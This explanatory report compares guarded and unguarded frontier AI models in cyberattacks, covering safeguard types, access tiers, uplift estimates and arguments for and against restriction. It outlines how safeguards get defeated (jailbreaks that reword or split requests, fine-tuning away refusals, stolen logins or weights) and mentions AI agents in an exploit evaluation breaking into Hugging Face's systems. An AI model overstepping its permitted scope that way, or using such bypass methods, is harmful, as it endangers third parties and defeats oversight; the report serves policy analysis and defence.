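# Guarded and unguarded frontier AI models in cyberattacks: what access controls change

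## What separates a guarded model from an unguarded one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. By 2026 the best of them could read the source code of a web browser or an operating system, find security flaws in it and write programs that exploit those flaws, often with no human help after the first instruction. The companies that build them, mainly Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), restrict access to that ability. The public gets a guarded model, whose safeguards refuse, block or monitor harmful requests. An unguarded model has the same or similar ability, but its safeguards are absent, switched off, removed or defeated.

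People disagree about whether this arrangement makes cyberattacks rarer. Much of the disagreement is about which part of an attack a model helps with and what the attacker could have done without it.

### The stages of an attack

Most intrusions follow a similar course. *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet from Scotland's Highland Council, divides it into survey, delivery, breach and affect. In the survey stage, the attacker looks for a way in by finding out which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and which employees have public email addresses. Delivery means getting into position to use a weakness, for example by emailing a malicious file. In the breach, the attacker uses the weakness to run commands on a machine or log in as somebody else. The attacker seldom wants just one machine, so they then move from computer to computer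 through the network (security workers call this lateral movement), collecting passwords and privileges. Finally, the attacker copies the data, encrypts it for ransom or destroys it.

Such a sequence is also called a kill chain. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body of the large AI developers, recommends looking for its bottlenecks, the steps that most often defeat attackers. Help with an easy step changes little. An attacker who already holds a stolen password may not need a software flaw at all, so a model's skill with software flaws may make little difference to that attack.

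### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Vulnerability discovery is finding a flaw in software that somebody could abuse, and exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working attack. A model can be good at discovery but nearly useless at exploit development.

A vulnerability on its own is "only a potential weakness", as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues put it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Reading the code closely is often enough to find one, such as a program that never checks the length of a message, and crashing the program is enough to show that the flaw is real. An exploit has to make the program do what the attacker wants despite the defences built into modern software, and that may take more than one flaw. The first might let the attacker read a little memory but not change it, for example, so the attacker would need a second or third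 to get further.

Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that people and automated tools had missed for 16 years, though the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into an attack. It also found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. It did write exploits for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine, by chaining two, three or sometimes four flaws.

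Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, was better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. It had found flaws in the Firefox browser, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a cleaner test, because the models did not have to find the flaws themselves. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives each model 41 known and already patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview was able to run code of its choice on 21 of them. No other model did so on any flaw under the same conditions, though one succeeded on two with custom tooling. Anthropic ran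 the tests on its own models, but the benchmark's developers checked the results. Mythos Preview lost its lead in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100% for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra also did far better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

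Attackers can benefit from writing exploits without finding any flaws themselves. Carlini and colleagues point out that much real-world harm comes from flaws that already have a patch, on machines whose owners have not installed it. The patch shows where the flaw was, so those machines are protected mostly by the time it takes someone to write an exploit. Defenders write exploits too, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that an exploit helps them prove how serious a suspected flaw is. Finding flaws and writing exploits are therefore both dual use, meaning useful to attackers and defenders.

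### Safeguards leave the ability in place

Developers leave a model's hacking ability in place and put safeguards around it because the ability is hard to prevent or remove. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic never trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working alone. In its survey of safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum concludes that removing all security knowledge from the training data would badly damage a model's legitimate uses. Researchers have also tried to make finished models "unlearn" a skill, but a modest amount of further training may bring it back.

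Developers use four main kinds of safeguard. Refusal training uses examples and graded answers to teach the model to turn down harmful requests. Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read a conversation and block it when it looks dangerous; some developers hand the blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it outright. Account checks establish who the user is and adjust the limits to match. Astra, for example, refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Monitoring checks for abuse across many requests, including patterns that no single request would reveal, and can lead to a ban.

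Refusal training is the only one of the four that changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. But the Frontier Model Forum finds that even here, current methods "modify surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities".

This is why a company can sell one set of weights in two forms. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Fable 5 has classifiers that catch requests related to cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted those safeguards on Mythos 5. More than 95% of Fable sessions never fall back to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5.

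The effect of removing a safeguard depends on which one is removed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared three versions of GPT-5.6 on requests for advanced help, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. The public version completed 1.5% of them. A version for approved defenders, without the outer layer of classifiers, completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests because nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training.

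OpenAI chose the requests and counted responses rather than working attacks. In ExploitBench's standard setting, the version that had completed 2% of the requests scored higher than the version that had completed 95%, though the order was reversed on ExploitGym, an easier exploit-writing test. The more reluctant model could therefore write exploits. Presumably it treated the benchmark as authorised work, but not the blunt requests.

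### How an unguarded model comes to exist

Unguarded models arise in several ways, and they differ most in who can get at them and in what the developer can do afterwards.

| Unguarded version | Who can reach it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal version, before or without a release | The developer's staff and its own automated systems | Watch it, limit it, shut it down |
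| Test configuration with safeguards off | Staff and invited outside evaluators | The same, if the test environment holds |
| Trusted-access version | Security workers and organisations that pass the developer's checks | Monitor use and withdraw access |
| Public model under a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards) | Anyone with an account and a jailbreak that works | Detect it, ban the account, close the gap |
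| Open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) with its refusals removed | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Nothing |
| Trusted-access version through a stolen login | The thief, or whoever buys the login | Notice and cancel it |
| Stolen weights | A thief with the hardware to run them | Nothing |

Developers add safeguards to a model that already has its abilities, so every guarded model starts out unguarded. They also switch safeguards off during tests, or set them to observe without blocking, to see what the model can do or would try to do. Such a model can cause damage even if no criminal gains access to it. In one OpenAI evaluation of exploit writing, the AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

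Trusted access comes in degrees, and a version that still refuses 98% of advanced requests is still largely guarded. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, ranging from one open to individual researchers with photo identification to one that admits at most 25 users per organisation after a review involving the US government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that more than 200 companies and governments had Mythos Preview by June. Each of them has logins that somebody could steal. The developers evidently recognise this risk, because OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September, and Anthropic makes its members replace the keys that their programs log in with at least every seven days.

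While a jailbreak works, it gives the attacker the public model's full ability. Attackers usually reword a request, break it into harmless-looking steps or set it in a different context. The most valuable jailbreak for them is a universal one, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a field. But the attacker is still using the developer's computers, where monitoring continues.

An open-weight model is downloaded without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring that run on a developer's servers, so refusal training is its only built-in safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens of them, can undo it. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would also have the model without the server-side safeguards and could try to undo its refusal training in the same way. To protect against theft, OpenAI has introduced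 stricter isolation for Astra and encrypts its checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Uplift

Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what the attacker's existing tools allow. Anthropic defines it as help towards serious harm that people "couldn't have received from other sources", such as search engines. Amazon's safety framework similarly counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

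In the simplest case uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

Uplift depends heavily on what the attacker would use without the frontier model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal gang breaks into 10 of every 100 targets with its ordinary tools, 25 with an open-weight model it already runs, and 30 with an unguarded frontier model. The frontier model's uplift is 20 points over the ordinary tools but only 5 over the open-weight model, so keeping it from the gang prevents 5 break-ins per 100 targets rather than 20. The uplift would be different for a gang without the skill to run an open-weight model, or for the first gang a year later, once it had a better open-weight model.

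Real measurements are scarce. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). The 157 participants tried to carry out attacks from start to finish, half of them with AI models and half without. Most differences between the two groups were too small to tell from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Half of the AI users ran into refusals.

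That result is useful for comparing beginners who had guarded models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with beginners who had no AI. We can infer little from it about how much more an unguarded model from late 2026 would help a criminal who already has an open-weight one. It also doesn't cover skilled state hackers. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers' risk thresholds mostly leave out these hackers too, although they may get less immediate help from a model and could do the most harm.

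### Three views of restriction

Three positions run through the debate over who should have these models:

- Restriction reduces attacks, because defenders can find and fix flaws with the strongest models while attackers have to do without them.
- Restriction only delays attacks, because attackers will soon get the same ability from a rival's model, an open-weight model or a jailbreak.
- Restriction hurts defenders more than attackers, because honest security workers run into the refusals and determined criminals find a way round them.

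The first two camps disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic argued for limited release in *Project Glasswing* (2026) but conceded in the same announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Both camps can accept that restriction gives defenders a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack. They disagree about how long that period lasts, and about whether defenders can patch enough software, and get the patches installed, before it ends.

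The third view depends on who bears the burden of the safeguards. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models in August 2026. Whether restriction is worthwhile despite this depends on how much ability the safeguards withhold, and on whether attackers can defeat or avoid them more easily than defenders can get vetted. All three views also need some evidence from actual attacks that attackers who could not get an unguarded frontier model did less damage as a result.

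## The case for restricting access

The main advocates of restricted access are Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell it. In June 2026, Axios called their approach "selective access" and described it as a way to control their best hacking models while making money from them. The companies argue that restricting access gives defenders a head start, makes attacks more expensive and more likely to fail, and lets a developer monitor a model on its own computers and cut off anyone who abuses it. Each of these benefits could exist without the others. For example, the head start is worth little if nobody installs the patches, but monitoring might still catch a criminal gang.

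### A head start for defenders

Widely used software contains security flaws that nobody has noticed for years. Anthropic attributes this to a shortage of people skilled enough to find and exploit them. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Once a model makes that skill easy to obtain, it matters a lot whether defenders or attackers can search for flaws first.

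If attackers and defenders got such a model on the same day, an attacker might need only one flaw and a working exploit, while the defenders would have to find the flaw, confirm it, write a patch and persuade everyone who runs the software to install it. Anthropic worries about this interim period, when flaws turn up quickly and patches arrive slowly. If defenders get the model first, they can do some of the slow work before attackers start.

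The head start can be useful even if it is temporary. Once everyone has installed a patch, the flaw is useless to attackers, however good their next model is. Developers can also run the model over new code before releasing it, so that fewer flaws get out. Anthropic could therefore predict in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and still hope for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

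OpenAI makes much the same argument. In August, it wrote that it wanted to equip trusted defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". Its September programme, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, offers $1 billion of subsidised access, training and technical support to people who protect essential services.

### Slower and more expensive attacks

One argument for guarding the models that anyone can use is that safeguards make misuse slower and harder. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that these models will always refuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) likewise conceded that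 no system could guarantee to stop all misuse without severely hurting defensive work.

For a criminal who hacks for profit, an attack is worth trying if

chance of success × expected takings > cost of the attempt

Safeguards make some otherwise profitable attacks unprofitable. Failed prompts and banned accounts raise the attacker's costs, and a refusal at a crucial step lowers the chance of success.

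Raising attackers' costs should work best against cheap attacks on many small targets, where each victim yields little. It should work less well against a spy agency, which may hardly care about the cost, or a ransomware gang that hopes to make millions. Anthropic expects attackers to keep trying to get round its safeguards because the capabilities they restrict are so valuable. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it for free until the developer notices, so this deterrent also depends on monitoring.

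### Monitoring and cutting off users

Requests to a hosted model pass through computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Anthropic requires all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, to be kept for 30 days, with limited exemptions. The purpose is to catch attacks spread over many requests and to study new jailbreaks, and Anthropic promises not to train models on the data. OpenAI may take action against an account when it detects suspicious activity. Developers can also repair a hosted model's safeguards for every user at once.

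None of this works for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can't take the copies back. A jailbreak that works on a copy today will still work on that copy in five years.

Anthropic also tries to stop rivals from copying the abilities of its hosted models. Fable 5 has classifiers meant to detect distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of Fable's answers. A rival could release the resulting model without safeguards, and Anthropic would have no control over it.

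Anthropic has turned away some business for the sake of monitoring. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, didn't support human review of automated warnings in October 2026, so Anthropic kept most Bedrock customers out of its programme for security workers. But Anthropic lets organisations that are already exempt from data retention use the less guarded models without leaving the usual 30 days of records. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers, but a thief with one of their logins would leave less evidence.

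A more basic limit of monitoring is that a request rarely shows whether the work is authorised. A hospital's own security testers and a gang planning to extort the hospital might ask for the same exploit in the same words. Both companies therefore check users' identities as well as their requests.

### How Anthropic restricted Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to the members of Project Glasswing: 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The choice of members follows from the aim of giving defenders a head start, because when Microsoft or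 the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. For most of its partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, far more than an invitation-only programme with about 200 members could reach.

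On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a public release. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 and called the new safeguards robust enough for general release. Anthropic had been improving them for months, and it set them to block too much rather than too little. Even so, only a week separated the two statements, and the UK's AI Security Institute had just a brief initial period to test the safeguards before the launch.

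Anthropic sold one model in two forms, which let it keep the head start while opening the model's other abilities to the public. Glasswing members could move to Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, for less than half the price of Mythos Preview. A US export-control directive interrupted access to both forms later that month.

The next large change came on 6 October, when Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program. The programme had previously offered security workers one level of access to the less capable Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos was available only through Glasswing. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and Glasswing members move to the highest. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justified the split on the grounds that the public models block most cyber work because it is dual-use and could help attackers, so defenders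 need separate access.

This widened access much more than the June expansion did. Anthropic had moved from restricting the model to restricting particular kinds of work with it. In April, only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. By October, an independent researcher with a paid account could apply to use a newer one, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days.

Anthropic still turns some applicants away. It considers whether it can confirm who an organisation is, whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and whether the work is ultimately for somebody else. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

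### How OpenAI widened access by stages

OpenAI relied less on a short list of members and more on verifying anyone who applied. It started its scheme as a pilot in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it added tiers, and users who passed the strictest checks could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this expansion with Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview the week before.

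By May, GPT-5.5 had three access levels: the public model, the same model with Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated them with two linked requests. The first was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The public model either flagged the chat or declined and suggested safer help, such as a tool for spotting vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on.

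The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. This time the trusted-access model declined and offered to help check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the live site and tested it successfully on the practice server. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI reorganised its access levels in August under the name Daybreak, and published an example of the same request sent to four versions of its models. The request was for a Mac program that gets past password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome, which thieves can use to take over accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both in its public version and with Daybreak Blue access, the level for defensive work. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused. Only the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers through Daybreak Red, wrote the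 program. Security researchers had complained about refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security work, far fewer than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

At the top level of access, OpenAI relies on what it knows about the user. It verifies identities, requires secure logins, monitors use and makes members attest that their work is authorised.

### The levels now in force

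Both companies had updated their access levels by November 2026. Anthropic's three tiers cover Mythos 5.2 and 5.1 as well as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work with Astra to a small group of testers because it had rated the model "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It then began to extend access through Daybreak Blue, and on 5 November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

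| Level | Who can use it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public models | Anyone | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Verified individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Approved organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
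| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations that pass a review involving the US government, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks that test power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks |
| OpenAI's public models | Anyone | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations | Defensive work with general models, including Astra for a growing group |
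| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations | Exploit validation and authorised attacks with GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage and election interference, along with any request with a stated malicious purpose. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, which would make a stolen login harder to use. The company planned to offer the model to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks. Riley noted that Google had given vetted defenders priority when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, so all three companies now restrict their strongest hacking models in some way.

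### What defenders found and fixed

Glasswing's members found flaws quickly. By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. By the end of July, the total had passed 129,000, and Anthropic classed 33,000 of these as high-risk, according to *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), an article from the South Korean outlet iNews24.

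Patching was much slower. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. By 22 May, Anthropic had checked 1,752 of these, mostly with help from outside security firms, and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. It estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, including some that nobody had checked first, and that 75 of the 530 had been patched.

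That is about one in seven of the serious flaws that maintainers knew about, and just over 1% of the suspected serious flaws that the model flagged. The count was early, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is made public, and Anthropic thought it had missed some unannounced patches. But it accepted that the low number reflected "a genuine problem". Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

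Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual. These are gains from the head start, but the patches protect only the people who install them.

Anthropic has since put more money into fixing vulnerabilities, and in August its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. But in October, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This is a significant admission from the company that argued for a head start. At that point, its own forecast left between two and eight months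 before many rivals would have comparable models.

### A better model or more searching?

Public records also show a jump in discoveries. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow because flaws take time to reach the public record.

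It's tempting to credit the whole rise to Mythos Preview, but the number of flaws found depends on two things:

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

A better model raises the second factor, and spending more on scans raises the first even if the model stays the same. Glasswing did both by giving its members a new model and up to $100 million in credits to run it. OpenAI's programme paid for further searches. Anthropic reported that Glasswing also prompted organisations outside it to scan their code with public models.

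Some evidence suggests that the extra searching mattered a lot. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence, because recognising a flaw already described is easier than finding it. Results from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, are stronger evidence. Its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. According to Epoch AI, curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Customers also used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, in the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security product.

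Mozilla found 271 flaws with the new model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. This suggests that the new model is better at finding flaws, but the increase, like the rise in public records, may partly reflect more searching. A fair test would run both models over the same code with the same budget.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. Its main improvements in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Those could still help defenders a good deal, because defenders spend so much of their time checking reports.

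If older models could have found most of the same flaws with enough spending, defenders owe much of the increase to the money and attention that came with Glasswing, and attackers can look for the same flaws with models they already have. Withholding Mythos Preview would then have given defenders a head start mainly by slowing attackers in turning those flaws into working exploits.

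## The case that restrictions only delay attackers

When one model refuses to help with an attack, the attacker can try another, so a safeguard blocks only the help that the attacker can't get elsewhere. People who think restrictions only delay attackers expect all of that help to be available elsewhere within months, however good the safeguard is.

### What a safeguard withholds when there are alternatives

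To judge a safeguard, we have to count both what the guarded model still does for the attacker and what the attacker's other tools can do:

reduction = unguarded ability − the larger of guarded ability and best substitute

Ability here could mean the number of successful break-ins per 100 attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang would succeed 40 times with an unguarded frontier model and 10 times with the guarded version. The reduction then depends on the gang's best substitute:

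| Successes with the best substitute | Successes with the best tool the gang can get | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |

At first the substitute makes no difference, because the guarded model is at least as useful. Once the substitute passes 10, each improvement to it reduces the safeguard's benefit, and making the safeguard stricter no longer helps. If the substitute is at 20, cutting the guarded model's help from 10 to zero would still leave the reduction at 20, and honest users would get more refusals.

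Even an equally capable rival model can replace a restricted one only to the extent that its own safeguards allow attackers to use it for attacks. But attackers can try several models, so among equally capable ones, the one with the weakest safeguards matters most.

The table also assumes the frontier model stays the same, but developers keep releasing better ones. If the substitute succeeds in 40 of 100 break-in attempts next year but the newest model would succeed in 60 if unguarded, guarding the newest model could still prevent 20 break-ins per 100 attempts. So restricting each new model can keep helping even after restricting an older one no longer does. To conclude that restriction is pointless because each restriction eventually stops helping, one must also assume that substitutes will catch up completely, or that attackers gain little from ability beyond some level.

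### Schneier's version

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches public policy at Harvard, called all attempts at control "futile", including vetted access, export controls and blocked queries. He argued that most controls apply in only one country and that most don't cover models people run on their own machines. He also thought they didn't account for how fast AI was developing worldwide, and he estimated any American lead at a few months.

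Schneier's main example was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which he said rivalled its American competitors. This overstated its ability to develop exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies a week before his essay, reported that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. But he was right that its safeguards would be little obstacle, as they didn't stop the model from attempting attacks in those tests.

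Schneier also stresses the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and coordinates its work. He argues that a cheap model with a good harness can match a frontier model, and that building a harness doesn't take a data centre. This is plausible for skilled attackers. However, Schneier wrote in an earlier essay, *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), that Fable 5 stood out because it didn't need a sophisticated harness. He said experienced developers had been able to get similar results since the previous year, and Fable put them "within easy reach of everyone". If so, novices have a much worse substitute for Fable than experts do, and restricting it would hold novices back more.

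### What AISLE tested

Schneier has repeatedly cited AISLE's test of small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the flaws that Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could give an attacker full control of a machine. One of the models cost 11 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process).

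AISLE gave the models a lot of help. It had already picked out the faulty function, so they didn't have to search the rest of the operating system. It also told them that the function handled login data from the network and that one length value came from the incoming message. These details pointed towards the flaw, which was that the program didn't check this length properly.

The models did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how very large numbers "wrap around" in a computer's arithmetic. Fort gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example of the hints in AISLE's prompts, but only one of the eight models worked out the whole flaw. Another, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

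After AISLE published its results, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's repaired code. AISLE then tested seven models on the repaired version. Only one correctly labelled it safe in all three runs, and three labelled it vulnerable every time. This makes the eight-out-of-eight result much less impressive, because a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have got the same score.

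False alarms matter more when a model has to search the code on its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has 10,000 functions and 10 contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags half of the safe functions will produce 4,995 false alarms. Fort accepts that the system around the model must filter these out, and he thinks that system matters more than the model.

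AISLE also told the models which of the usual defences were missing and asked how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible outlines. But Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of data and the flaw left room for about 304, so Mythos Preview had split the data across 15 requests. None of the small models thought of splitting the data when AISLE described the space limit. Several suggested other solutions, which AISLE didn't test.

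Fort acknowledges most of these limits. He calls the results an upper bound on how well the models would do if they scanned code on their own, and he doesn't claim that they could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. He argues that a good harness would narrow the search to short pieces of code anyway. That may be true, but choosing the right piece is a large part of the work, and his test didn't measure it.

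Others have described the test less carefully. Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that AISLE had replicated the vulnerabilities Anthropic found, and in July he credited a "more sophisticated harness", although AISLE used no harness and sent the models plain questions without giving them tools. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists several other commentators who cited the test, and objects that the models had been told where to look.

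AISLE's record on live software is better evidence for the substitution argument. The startup's AI system found all 12 flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credited it with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. AISLE had been doing this work since mid-2025, so skilled people could evidently find serious flaws before Mythos Preview existed. Its system used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, and specialists had spent a year building it. Well-funded attackers could presumably build something similar.

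Substitutes therefore come closer to matching restricted models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on a set of tests that mostly measure exploit writing.

### How soon others catch up

In June, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies "could release them without safeguards that prevent misuse".

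In April, Anthropic expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with hacking ability similar to Mythos', according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos on some tests, and Axios concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected.

Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was "generally available" but did not mention that OpenAI guarded the public version. The substitution argument depends on when attackers can get a comparable model without effective safeguards, which may be well after a second company builds one.

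Open-weight models are the obvious candidates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that they were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber tests from July, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at 6 to 7 months. Both estimates roughly match the early part of Anthropic's forecast. However, AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

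On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) also warned that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

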